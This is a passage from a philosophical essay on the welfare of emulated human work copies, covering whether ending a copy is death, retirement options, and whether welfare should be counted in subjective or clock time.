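Galbraith and colleagues (2024) found an exception to the usual pattern. They surveyed 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world, many of them Indigenous and most with cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about what people report in rich countries. So a very low cash income doesn't by itself make people dissatisfied with their lives. But these communities get much of what they need without buying it, and their members live among family and friends. An emulation would have to pay for all of its running time, and a work copy would have left its family with the original line.

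Satisfaction with life also differs from feeling good during the day. Bryson and MacKerron point out that people value their jobs highly when they reflect on their lives, and that losing a job makes them much less satisfied until they find another. Yet Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed people could make up for their sadness by spending more of the day on things they enjoy. For a hedonist, this suggests that the benefits of work are easy to overrate. On a desire or objective-list theory, it suggests that studies of passing feelings leave out much of what makes work good for people, such as being useful and doing something well.

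### From these workers to emulations

Some of the unpleasantness of work for the people in these studies must have come from sore backs, bad sleep and long journeys, which an emulation could avoid. But like Hanson's workaholics, most of them had a life outside work, and a dull hour is easier to bear with dinner and a friend to look forward to.

Most of the workers in these studies could also quit. People who hated a job had often left it before researchers contacted them, so the averages describe workers who had so far chosen to stay. The evidence is therefore too optimistic for copies that can't quit, though it may be about right for copies that can.

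Selection could matter more than either of these. The figure of 61 is an average over thousands of ordinary workers, but an employer of emulations would look for a few extraordinary ones. Whether this helps the copies depends on how strongly enjoyment of work correlates with output across people. Suppose both follow a bell curve and an employer picks the most productive person in a million, who is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation is 0.2, her expected enjoyment is 0.2 × 4.75 = 0.95 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 83% of workers. If there is no correlation, her expected enjoyment is average, and if the correlation is −0.2, it is in the bottom fifth.

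The experiments with comedy clips and call centres measure how a better mood affects output, so they don't show whether the people who produce most also enjoy their work most. That correlation could also differ between jobs. It might be positive for surgeons, who need to care about what they do, and close to zero for people who check invoices. It might also weaken at the extremes, where a few people work intensely for reasons that have little to do with pleasure.

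## Whether an hour-long copy has a life of its own

An employer who can't find a plumber who enjoys the job could instead copy one who has just had a good holiday. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a case like Hanson's plumber, except that the original never works and spends every day on holiday. Each morning her employer makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure and starts work in a good mood. Yet 1,000 of the 1,001 people running that day spend it working, so about 99.9% of the time they live through is work.

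A 24-hour shift is too long by Hanson's fatigue figures, but the employer could start a fresh batch of 1,000 copies every hour from the same morning's file, and the proportions would stay the same. The holiday would use 24 hours of hardware a day, compared with 24,000 for the copies, so it would pay for itself if it raised their output by more than 0.1%.

A single holiday could serve many copies. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined an emulation who buys herself a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational coach. She then saves a copy of herself, runs it for each big job, and resets it afterwards. The seven weeks use about 1,200 hours of hardware time, or about four seconds per job if spread over a million one-hour jobs. The copies' knowledge would slowly go out of date, because none of them could remember anything after the coaching, but this might not matter much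 for routine work.

### Three ways to score the same day

Suppose the original line is awake for 16 hours a day and her holiday is worth +2 an hour, or +32 a day. While she is awake, her employer runs 16 batches of 1,000 one-hour copies. Suppose also that she has had a full year of days like this, worth +11,680, and that we count nothing before that.

We could score a copy by its own hour alone, or by everything it remembers plus that hour. We could also score the original line's day together with all the copies that branch off from it. The results are very different:

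| Welfare of an hour of work | Copy's own hour | Remembered year plus the hour | Original line's day plus 16,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +11,679 | −15,968 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +11,679.9 | −1,568 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +11,680.1 | +1,632 |

If the copy's own hour is all that counts, the work itself has to be worth experiencing, because the copy has no free time afterward to make up for an unpleasant hour.

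Counting the original line and all her copies together gives nearly the same verdict. If her day of leisure is worth *H*, and she has *n* copies whose hour of work is worth *w* each, the total is positive when

$$H + nw > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad w > -\frac{H}{n}$$

With 16 copies a day, one person's holiday outweighs the work as long as each hour of work is better than −2. With 16,000 copies, each hour must be better than −0.002, so the holiday can make up for only very slight unpleasantness.

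If we count the remembered year as part of a copy's life, every copy's life looks very good, however bad the work is. But that year happened only once, so adding up the remembered lives of the 16,000 copies from a single day gives nearly 187 million points of welfare, when the year contained only 11,680. This score may fairly describe one copy's life, but we can't use it to total the welfare of many copies.

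The original's good past also doesn't excuse an employer who gives a copy bad work. The original would have had her year on the beach whether or not he made the copy. If welfare simply adds up and the work is worth −1, making one more copy lowers each of the three scores by 1, whether or not the copy's life counts as good on that score. Similarly, a person's wonderful life so far is no reason to give her a miserable afternoon.

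### Remembered rest

The memory of a holiday can still make the hour of work better. If it improves the copy's mood, it might raise the hour from −0.1 to +0.1, making the copy's own hour good on balance instead of bad. The memory could also make the hour worse, because checking invoices may feel worse to someone who was on a beach an hour ago than to someone who has been doing it for weeks. A human back from leave can also look forward to the next holiday, which an hour-long copy can't do.

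Some philosophers think the past also matters for reasons unrelated to mood. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a period in someone's life depends on how its events fit together as a story, as well as on how good each moment is. He compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in satisfaction with one that starts in bliss and ends in misery. Even if the moments add up to the same total, most people prefer the life that improves. By this standard the copy does badly, since it goes from a year of leisure to an hour of work and then ends.

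But Velleman cares about how later events change the significance of earlier ones, not about improvement in itself. In another of his examples, a person has ten bad years of marriage and then becomes happy. She might divorce and quickly find somebody better, or she and her husband might learn from their troubles and become happy together. Velleman thinks her life goes better if the marriage recovers, even if she feels just as happy either way, because then the bad years weren't wasted.

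A surgeon's copy remembers twenty years of learning to operate, and its single hour of surgery is what that training was for. A remembered week on the beach has no such connection to fixing a burst pipe. So if the past can add to the value of an hour of work, remembered effort probably adds more than remembered rest.

Critics of this view doubt that the order of events affects how good a life is. They say two lives with the same total wellbeing are equally good. The improving life may seem better only because we imagine the person enjoying her success more after her struggles, which would make the totals unequal. If the critics are right, a remembered holiday affects the copy's welfare only through its mood.

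The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between welfare as people experience it and welfare as they remember it. In an experiment published in 1993, he and his colleagues asked volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

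Econlib's *A Kahnemanian Theory of Funerals* applies the idea to whole lives. Death is usually a bad ending, so a good funeral may help the people left behind by giving them a better one to remember. An employer could similarly give a work copy two pleasant minutes before ending it. In its last few seconds, the copy might look back and think the whole hour had been lovely. The two minutes would be worth having, but they wouldn't make the sixty minutes before them any better.

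After that, nobody remembers the hour. If a researcher asked the original line about her life, she could truthfully describe years of leisure, but those years would be about a thousandth of the time that she and her copies had lived. A survey of emulations that left out work copies would provide almost no evidence about the welfare of the workforce.

Schechtman (2022) explains that people can look at their lives from the present moment or as a whole, and that many accounts of living well rank one perspective above the other. Velleman denies that either has to come first. This seems right for the copy, because a good life doesn't make a wretched hour at its end any less wretched.

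### Death or a forgotten evening

If ending a copy is like killing someone, even a pleasant hour of work ends in a terrible harm. Hanson expects emulations to see the copy instead as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. His blog post *Is Forgotten Party Death?* compares the copy's life to an evening you won't remember the next day. Alexander finds the post disquieting but explains the attitude well. If a thousand other copies of you exist, going to sleep and not waking up may feel like handing over to another version of yourself.

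Alexander adds that the forecast hardly depends on whether this attitude is correct, because some emulations would hold it, and those are the ones who would volunteer to be copied for short tasks. As with the over-optimistic lawyer, their willingness is poor evidence that the attitude is correct.

A work copy that leaves notes for the original line is in much the same position as the philosopher Derek Parfit was when he took certain sleeping pills. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Pablo Stafforini quotes under the heading *amnesia*, Parfit says the pills left him awake for an hour but with no later memory of the second half. During that half-hour, he was psychologically continuous with himself in the past but not in the future. He calls this a "psychological branch-line". If he made a decision then, he had to leave himself a letter about it, as if to someone else, and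 he once found such a letter under his razor.

Parfit lost half an hour whenever he took a pill, but nobody thinks he died. If ending a work copy is similar, the copy loses an hour out of a long life. A 50-year-old copy that has been awake 16 hours a day has lived through about 292,000 waking hours, and the original line shares all but the last.

However, Parfit woke up in the same bed with the same brain, and nobody else was living his life in the meantime. A copy's original is still living, and the copy could phone them. Parfit's Branch-Line Case is closer to the copy's situation. A scanner sends a complete blueprint of you to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but the scanner also damages your heart and leaves you with a few days to live. You can talk to the replica, who will carry on with your life. Parfit thinks this should be a great comfort to you, although most people would find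 it little comfort. He thinks that what matters in survival is the continuation of your memories, intentions and character, so dying when you have a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit (1987) doubts that identity is what matters in survival, partly because it seems too sharp a notion to matter so much. He imagines that surgeons will replace some of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace 1%, he will clearly survive. If they replace them all, most of us would say he won't. If they replace half, or nine-tenths, it is hard to say whether the resulting person would be him, even though we know exactly what the surgeons will do. It would be odd if everything he cared about in survival depended on one more cell.

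A reader of Overcoming Bias wasn't reassured by arguments of this kind. He asked what good a copy elsewhere would do him if somebody shot him in the face, and whether a court should acquit a woman who had given birth to more people than she had killed. An employer could avoid the pain of such a death by ending copies in their sleep, and the comparison with children is weak because children don't share their mother's memories. But he is right that one copy's survival doesn't show that nothing happened to the other. He also pointed out that two copies who split twenty years ago might have completely different memories and personalities.

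The time since copying matters a great deal. Hanson's comparison with a forgotten evening is fairly convincing for a copy that has run for an hour, but not at all convincing for one that has worked a whole career. He thinks some very fast workers might spend their entire subjective lifetimes building a single software system. If an employer ended one of them after thirty years, the memories, friendships and changes of mind from those years would be lost, and the original line would be more like a distant relative than a continuation. Hanson says it isn't clear whether the shared identity of copies would fade gradually or in steps as they grew apart.

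The comparison also works only if somebody wakes up the next morning. In Alexander's illustration, the original line does. But if an employer owns a single saved file and reruns it for every job, nobody does, because the saved life never continues past each copy's hour. The commenter who proposed the seven-week package wondered whether a copy might work willingly for the sake of its "main consciousness", but doubted that anyone would think a copy without one had a life worth living.

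Even where the comparison works, it applies only to the copy's ending, not to its hour of work. Doctors sometimes give patients a drug that leaves them awake during an unpleasant procedure but unable to remember it. Most patients are probably glad to forget, but the procedure was still unpleasant while it lasted. Likewise, an hour of work at a welfare level of −1 counts as −1 whether or not anyone remembers it.

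### The copy's loss

Thomas Nagel, in his essay *Death* (1970), gives the best-known account of why dying is bad for the person who dies. Being dead doesn't feel like anything, so the harm can't be an unpleasant experience. Death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that she would have had if she had gone on living. Philosophers call this the deprivation account, and we can write the loss as

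$$\text{loss} = V_{\text{if the life continues}} - V_{\text{if it ends now}}$$

How much a copy loses when it is ended therefore depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. If its employer would have made it work for another ten hours at −1 an hour, ending it prevents 10 points of misery. If it would have had a week's rest at +2 for each waking hour, it loses 224 points. If it would have had forty years of retirement at the same rate, it loses 467,200. That is far more than most people lose when they die of old age, because the copy has a mature mind and no failing body.

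The fact that nobody was ever going to pay for those forty years doesn't settle whether the copy has lost them, though an employer might argue that it does. By the employer's reasoning, a man who is shot a minute before another gunman would have shot him loses only a minute, and few people would accept that as the measure of what was done to him. Defenders of the deprivation account disagree about which comparison to use, and for copies the answer could depend on whether retirement was affordable, not just on whether anyone planned to provide it.

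Parfit's followers have a better reply. Much of what the copy wanted from its future will still happen to the original, who will see their husband tonight and finish the novel. The copy loses a separate future of its own, but an hour earlier the person it came from expected only one future. The loss is real, but it is perhaps more like missing the chance of a second life than losing the only one.

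Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), adjusts the deprivation account for how closely a person is connected to her own future. He calls the result her *time-relative interest* in going on living. It helps to explain why many people think that the death of a newborn, who loses perhaps eighty years, is less bad than the death of a 20-year-old, who loses sixty. The newborn has hardly any memories, plans or beliefs to connect her with the adult she would have become. With invented weights of 0.1 for the newborn and 0.9 for the 20-year-old, the losses are

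- newborn: 0.1 × 80 years = 8
- 20-year-old: 0.9 × 60 years = 54

An hour-old copy has an adult's memories and plans, so it would be as closely connected to its own retirement as any other 50-year-old. An employer who hopes it counts like the newborn would therefore be mistaken. If the weight is 0.9 and the copy has forty good years ahead of it, its loss would be 0.9 × 40, or 36.

The survival of the original line is also less reassuring on McMahan's view. He thinks a person survives only if enough of the same brain keeps working, so even an exact replica on Mars isn't a way of surviving. It is unclear what "the same brain" means for software that can move between machines. Still, a copy that runs on its own hardware while the original line runs elsewhere seems to be a separate individual by this standard, and ending it seems to be a death.

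Parfit and McMahan disagree about this for humans too, and emulation wouldn't settle it. An employer could ask any number of copies how they felt about ending, but the answers would only show which view the copies held.

### Fear of the ending

A copy can dread its end even if ending doesn't harm it. The earlier copy's hour was worth +30. If dread lowered its welfare by 4 in each of the last ten minutes, the total would fall to −10. Someone who thinks ending is no worse than forgetting would still have to count that dread.

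Employers could avoid this most easily by copying people who share Hanson's attitude. Another reader of Overcoming Bias predicted that almost everyone who knew about emulation would demand cryptographic proof that nobody would delete them. He may be right, but employers would need only a few people who wouldn't demand it.

An employer could also hide the ending from the copy. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so a copy might not know whether it was the original line with an evening ahead of it. This would reduce the copy's dread, but not whatever it loses by ending. A person who dies in her sleep at 30 feels no fear but still loses fifty years. On a desire theory, the copy is also worse off because it wants an evening at home and never gets it, even if it never finds out.

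### Retirement as an alternative

In Hanson's account, some work copies retire instead of ending, and running a retired copy very slowly costs little. Retirement would give a copy some leisure to offset its work. If leisure is worth +2 an hour and work −1, half an hour of retirement makes up for an hour of work, and anything beyond that is a gain. While the retirement lasted, nobody would have to decide whether ending is death.

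A copy that retires to run at a slow speed might not live long. Hanson notes that its life expectancy depends on the stability of the civilisation around it. Alexander imagines a war destroying the data centres after the retiree has enjoyed a couple of subjective minutes. At a welfare of +2 an hour, two minutes are worth less than +0.1.

Alexander also describes a lottery in which thousands of copies pool their retirement savings. At retirement, one copy chosen at random lives on everybody's savings, and the rest disappear. If each of 1,000 copies has saved enough for one week, the winner gets about 19 years, and each copy's expected retirement is still a week. For hour-long copies, Parfit would presumably see little to regret, since the winner remembers almost everything that the losers do. If they had all spent thirty years in different jobs, the winner would remember only one of those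 careers, and on the deprivation account 999 people would have died.

Employers could also stop a copy and keep the file. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so storage must cost little compared with running. A stored copy feels nothing, and it may have lost very little if someone restarts it later. If nobody ever restarts it, its life is no longer than if its employer had erased it.

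Some copies could not safely retire among other people. Hanson expects the police to use copies that search through private information and report only crimes. Such a copy would remember everything else it had read, so its employer would have to end it, store it, or let it retire alone.

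## How to count time that passes faster for the worker

A copy that retires at a thousandth of human speed could run for a century and experience about five weeks. A copy that works at a thousand times human speed experiences five weeks in under an hour. If both are content throughout, they may have had equal amounts of contentment, or the first may have had a hundred years of it and the second less than an hour, depending on whether we count experienced time or clock time.

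### Fast minds and slow afternoons

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describe an emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed and watches the world through a camera. While a dropped coffee mug falls, the emulation finishes the morning paper and sends a few emails, because one second of clock time gives it about 17 minutes of thinking.

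They contrast this with ordinary mistakes about time. Someone may think it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. Someone on cocaine may feel that more time has passed than really has, but the drug probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic operations. More likely, the user jumps from thought to thought and spends less time on each.

A fast emulation needn't feel that time is passing slowly. If its office and colleagues also run at speed 1,000, an afternoon there seems as long as an afternoon anywhere else. But a bored worker can find that an afternoon drags at any speed. A single stretch of work can therefore have three lengths: clock time, subjective time and *felt duration*. If a copy at speed 1,000 checks invoices for a subjective hour, the work takes 3.6 seconds of clock time, and its felt duration may be two hours because the invoices are dull.

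Counting felt duration would change the totals even at speed 1. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) points out that agonising times seem longest and enjoyable ones shortest, which supports pessimism if apparent length is what counts. The copy whose hour was worth +30 got +40 from its 40 good minutes and −10 from its 20 bad ones. If the good minutes seemed half as long as they were and the bad ones twice as long, the total would be 20 − 20, or zero. Running the copy faster doesn't change the balance between good and bad minutes, because it speeds up both equally.

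### The principle and the case for it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a *principle of subjective rate of time*, under which the subjective length of an experience counts wherever its length matters in itself. Subjective length here depends on how fast a mind runs, not on whether time seems to drag. They don't argue for the principle, but they show how much could depend on it. Suppose a court sentences an emulation running at speed 1,000 to four years in prison. Four years on the clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in 35 hours. Or suppose a human and an AI running at speed 1,000 are both in pain. On the principle, each minute that a doctor delays means almost 17 more hours of pain for the AI. On the opposing view, clock time counts, and a minute of equally intense pain is equally bad for both.

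*Subjective Duration*, by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013), gives an example that makes the principle attractive. You have to spend an hour in constant pain, but you can choose whether someone first doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain. If they do, the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain, so the commonsense choice is to refuse.

Vacchablogga gives a short argument for the same conclusion. If two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they are equally good or bad. An hour of processing invoices at speed 1 and the same hour at speed 1,000 are exactly alike for the worker, so they are equally good or bad. The post also considers an argument for clock time, which assumes the point in dispute, that the rate of experience doesn't matter. The argument is that ten minutes of pain is ten one-minute pains, and more pain is worse than less.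 But more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the rate of experience differs.

### Mogensen on racing thoughts

Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that nobody has explained subjective duration in a way that makes it matter for welfare. He asks what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and whether more of that would make a pain worse. If it wouldn't, we have no reason to care whether a fast digital mind has more of it than a human does.

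For a difference in felt time to matter, something about the experience itself has to be different, not just the person's belief about how long it lasted. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes and is sure it was five has still had six minutes of pain.

People in accidents often report that time slowed down. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think this happens because people think much faster in an emergency, so events seem slow compared with their thoughts. Their explanation fits an experiment by Stetson and colleagues (2007), in which people in free fall watched a rapidly alternating display. They later judged that the fall had lasted a long time, but they couldn't pick out changes any faster than usual, so their perception hadn't sped up.

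Mogensen finds this a plausible account of why time seems to slow down. But he sees no reason why a pain should be worse because the person feeling it thinks quickly. Fast thinking could make the pain more intense, for example if she spends the extra thoughts on dread, but then the pain is worse because of its intensity, not the speed of her thinking. He also doubts that there is a natural unit for measuring how much thinking happens in very different minds. He compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

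The worry about units hardly applies to work copies, because two copies of the plumber at speeds 1 and 1,000 can go through the same steps, with the faster one taking a thousandth of the time. The main objection also fits accidents better than fast emulations. In an accident, a person's thoughts speed up but the pain does not, whereas speeding up a whole emulation speeds up both.

### Mogensen on frames of experience

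On the other account that Mogensen takes seriously, experience comes in separate frames, like a film. Karl Ernst von Baer suggested this in the nineteenth century. In Carla Merino-Rajme's version (2014), each frame counts as one unit of felt time, so an event feels longer if it takes up more frames.

There is some evidence for frames. Under steady light, people sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Herzog and colleagues (2020) showed people a stream of lines with small sideways shifts, and found that two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were much closer together. This suggests that vision updates in batches. Mogensen also cites White (2018), a critical review of evidence of this kind.

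Suppose that frames exist and that a faster mind has more of them per second. Mogensen still rejects the argument that, because pain consists of frames, more frames of pain must be more pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, Mogensen argues, and counting frames gives absurd results for it. If such a mind has one unbroken frame between two periods of unconsciousness, eight hours of pain would count as no worse for it than one second.

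He then looks for another reason to care about frames. More of them might let a person feel finer changes in a pain, and some philosophers think intense pain is disproportionately bad. Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, and the pain alternates between 2 and 8. Its average badness is (4 + 64) ÷ 2, or 34. A mind too slow to notice the changes might feel a steady 5 instead, with a badness of only 25. But this assumes that slower minds feel the average, which is a guess, and it gives no reason to count extra frames when the pain is steady.

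Frames might also matter if there are gaps between them. Perhaps people are conscious only in brief flashes and never notice the unconscious gaps. If each flash lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, a person in pain is really in pain for a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. A mind with more frames per second might have flashes of the same length and shorter gaps. At the limit it would have no gaps at all, which would multiply its pain by

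$$\frac{x+y}{x} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

If consciousness came in flashes of 30 milliseconds with gaps of 70, to use invented numbers, a clock hour of pain for a sped-up mind could be at most about 3.3 times as bad as an ordinary hour. For it to be 1,000 times as bad at speed 1,000, ordinary people would have to be conscious for at most a thousandth of their waking lives. Mogensen adds that this wouldn't show that subjective time determines how bad the pain is, because the pain would be worse only by filling more clock time.

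Responding to Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Michael St. Jules noted that the limit disappears if the flashes are instantaneous. We could then only count the flashes, not add up their lengths, and a thousand times as many flashes would be a thousand times as much pain. He also asked what we should say about such minds if we measure pain by the clock, since their pain would take up no time. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think about more.

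Lowering a processor's clock rate doesn't slow the signals inside it. The processor just waits longer between steps, and another reader thought this waiting mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, someone who counts clock time should give the same total for the same work at any speed an employer sets this way, because the copy is active for the same length of time. This doesn't apply to a copy that is fast because its employer moved it to better hardware, where each step takes less time.

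### The same life at different speeds

Many people find the principle most convincing when they imagine running one life at several speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her life, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Every simulated Simone has the same experiences, so it seems her pleasures and pains must be worth the same each time.

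The obvious reason to count subjective time is that no Simone could tell which simulation she was in. To check this, we have to decide which moments to compare. Twenty minutes of clock time after the start, one Simone is grown up and another is a newborn. They match if we compare them on their thirtieth birthdays instead, but that comparison already uses subjective time.

One pain can be worse than another even if their moments can be paired so that they match. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second or for two. If we pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, each pair feels the same, but the longer pain is surely still worse. This example also defeats Vacchablogga's argument if "exactly alike" means only that the moments match in pairs. It doesn't refute the principle itself, because a mind running at a constant speed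 also goes through twice as much subjective time in two seconds as in one.

Someone could argue instead that the simulations are equally good because they all perform the same computation. The Turing machine, a standard model of computing, specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known gap in the model, since real thinking takes time. But the argument doesn't need Turing machines. Two physical brains could go through the same events, with every signal and every pause taking half as long in the second. If we count clock time, the second brain's life contains half as much joy and half as much suffering, even though the same things happen in it. That is hard to believe, though it is also hard to explain why.

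Jason Schukraft, who has studied how animals experience time, argues by analogy with intensity. What matters about an electric shock is how bad it feels, not how strong the current is, so perhaps we should also count how long it seems to last. Mogensen replies that the analogy supports a different conclusion. If you burn your hand on a stove, it doesn't matter how long you touched the stove, only how long the burning sensation lasts, which we can measure with a clock.

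Mogensen concludes that we should give fast digital minds significantly less weight, and that this could greatly reduce our estimates of how much they will add to total welfare. For animals, Schukraft had put the chance that there are morally relevant differences in the rate of experience at 70%. Mogensen thinks 10–30% is more plausible, though he doesn't hold the figure firmly, and he gives none for emulations. If we borrowed 20% and took an average over the two views, a clock hour at speed 1,000 would count as

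$$0.2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 1 \approx 201$$

ordinary hours. So a fairly sceptical reader who averages like this would cut the weight of a fast worker's clock hour by a factor of five, which still leaves it very large.

Mogensen doesn't offer a positive argument for clock time either. In the working-paper version of *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), Mogensen calls clock time the natural alternative to felt duration but gives some credence to the view that neither matters fundamentally.

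### Lee's doubts about measuring experience

If Lee is right, both ways of counting are in doubt. He thinks experience is a series of brief windows, each presenting a short stretch of events at once, such as one note following another. In his view, a sense of how long something lasted occurs within a single window, such as one in which you look back on a pain, and a long stretch of experience has no felt length of its own.

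Part of Lee's evidence comes from illusions. In a series of otherwise identical items, the odd one seems to last longer than the rest. If the whole stream of experience stretched at that moment, an odd sound should make a flickering light seem to flicker more slowly, but Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) found that it doesn't. Lee also rejects the idea that felt length is the amount of information a person takes in, because closing your eyes greatly reduces that amount without making time seem to speed up.

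Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, who each spend five minutes in equally intense pain. Any given event seems to last twice as long to Slowly as to Quickly. Slowly may remember a longer ordeal, but the pain is the same in every window, so Lee finds no relevant difference between the two pains themselves. By similar reasoning, he finds no intrinsic difference in experience between five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain in one person.

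Lee admits that this is hard to accept. Nobody would worry less about a painful operation because a doctor promised to make it seem short in retrospect. He also acknowledges that it is a serious problem for hedonists, who need to add up pleasure and pain, and for almost everyone else, since nearly every theory gives some weight to the amount of pain.

The problem may be less serious than he suggests. Even if a person can't feel how many windows a pain fills, the number could still determine how bad the pain is. Ten people with headaches are worse off than one, although nobody feels all ten headaches. Counting windows would fit with measuring pain in subjective time, because a copy at speed 1,000 presumably has a thousand times as many windows per second. Mogensen's objection about minds whose experience is continuous would also apply to this approach.

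### Adding up over the worker

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the principle against Mogensen with a thought experiment. Someone lifts a headset off you in an arcade, and you remember that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. The machine may have run your brain fast enough for you to live through all those years, or it may have let you play for a few minutes and given you false memories of decades. If welfare is measured by clock time, the two games contain the same amount, provided the average feeling was the same. But it is very hard to accept that a whole life, with everyone you loved in it, was worth no more than a few minutes of play.

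The author accepts that subjective time is the speed of thought, but argues that Mogensen considers the wrong thoughts. We usually imagine faster thinking as a racing mind, which does seem irrelevant to how bad a pain is. But if the deepest and most effortless part of a person's thinking sped up, the world around her would seem to move in slow motion. The author describes this as speeding up the thoughts that *are* the person, not just the thoughts she has.

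This suggests another way to add up welfare. On what the thesis calls a container view, welfare is an amount of value in the world at each moment, and we total it over time as we might total rainfall. On a subject view, welfare matters only because it is good or bad for somebody, so we should total it over how much of that person's mental life it happens to. *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time* describes the result as a parametric integral. If *w(t)* is momentary welfare at clock time *t* and *s(t)* is speed, we can write the two totals as

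$$V_{\text{clock}} = \int w(t)\,dt \qquad V_{\text{subjective}} = \int w(t)\,s(t)\,dt$$

The thesis considers a response from Mogensen that we *are* our feelings, which would leave no separate subject over whom to add them up. Its author is drawn to counting subjective time but admits to having no fully satisfying principle for doing so, and could not choose half a second of agony that lasted a million subjective years over one ordinary second of agony.

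Speed matters less on some theories of welfare than on others. *Draft Amnesty Week Response* suggests that hedonism is compatible with either view, and that some achievements don't depend on subjective time. Balancing a set of accounts correctly is the same achievement whether it takes the copy an hour or 3.6 seconds.

For work copies, subjective time seems a better measure than clock time, because running a whole copy faster changes nothing in its life except its relation to the outside world. Mogensen shows that the intuition in favor of subjective time lacks a good explanation, but nobody has given a better one for preferring clock time.

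### One speed or several

If a copy runs at one speed throughout, the dispute can't affect whether its life is worth living. When *s* is constant, the formulas give

$$V_{\text{subjective}} = s \times V_{\text{clock}}$$

The totals in subjective time and clock time always have the same sign, because speed is positive. If a copy's hour is worth +30 at speed 1, the same hour at speed 1,000 is still worth +30 in subjective time, but +0.03 in clock time. An hour of fear worth −120 in subjective time would be worth −0.12 in clock time at that speed. This assumes that changing the speed doesn't change momentary welfare, which might not be true for a fast worker who has to keep waiting for a slow world.

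The choice of measure still affects how much a life counts relative to others. In an hour of clock time, an employer could run one copy at speed 1, or a thousand copies one after another at speed 1,000, each for one subjective hour. If the work is equally pleasant for all of them, the thousand copies together have a thousand times as much welfare as the single copy when welfare is measured over subjective time, but the same amount when it is measured over clock time.

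Mixing speeds can change the verdict on a single life. Suppose a worker spends ten clock hours at its desk at speed 1, and then one clock hour on a beach at speed 16:

| | Clock hours | Speed | Welfare per hour | Subjective total | Clock total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Leisure | 1 | 16 | +1 | +16 | +1 |
| Both | 11 | | | +6 | −9 |

The life is worth living if we count in subjective time, but not if we count in clock time. If the employer swaps the speeds, so that the worker has one clock hour of work at speed 16 and ten of leisure at speed 1, the total becomes −6 in subjective time and +9 in clock time.

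More generally, suppose the worker lives through *A* subjective hours of work at speed *a* and welfare *w*, and *B* subjective hours of leisure at speed *b* and welfare *l*. The totals are

$$V_{\text{subjective}} = Aw + Bl \qquad V_{\text{clock}} = \frac{Aw}{a} + \frac{Bl}{b}$$

If the public judged employers by clock totals, an employer could therefore make his record look better by running the unpleasant hours fast and the pleasant ones slowly. A worker who spent 72 subjective hours a week in misery at speed 1,000 would add only about four minutes of misery a week to the employer's record. The worker would be no better off from its own point of view, which is a strong practical reason not to judge employers this way.

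### What speed costs

On Hanson's assumption that cost is proportional to speed, a clock hour at speed *s* costs *cs*, where *c* is the cost of an hour at speed 1. The welfare that each unit of money buys is then

$$\text{subjective: } \frac{ws}{cs} = \frac{w}{c} \qquad \text{clock: } \frac{w}{cs}$$

The speed at which a mind runs makes no difference to how much welfare a budget buys if we count subjective time, but halving the speed doubles that welfare if we count clock time. The money for one pleasant hour at human speed would pay for 1,000 clock hours at a thousandth of that speed, so a philanthropist who counted clock time would run happy minds ever more slowly. At a billionth of human speed, one pleasant subjective second would last 32 years by the clock and count as 32 years of pleasure.

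This is an awkward result for counting welfare by clock time. The welfare that a budget buys keeps growing as the copies slow down, then drops to zero when they stop, because a stopped copy feels nothing. By this count, the philanthropist would do the most good by running minds as slowly as possible without stopping them.

Memory puts a limit on how cheap slow minds can be. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an emulation needs about the same amount of memory at any speed. Suppose, with an invented figure, that memory costs a thousandth as much as computing does at speed 1. In units of that computing cost, a subjective hour at speed *s* then costs

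$$1 + \frac{0.001}{s}$$

A subjective hour costs about 1 at ordinary speed, 2 at a thousandth of it, and 1,001 at a millionth. Someone who counts subjective time now has a reason to avoid extremely slow speeds. Someone who counts clock time would still choose the slowest speed available, because a clock hour costs *s* + 0.001, which falls with *s*, though slowing down further saves little once memory makes up most of the cost.

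### Ten-minute holidays and five-year weekends

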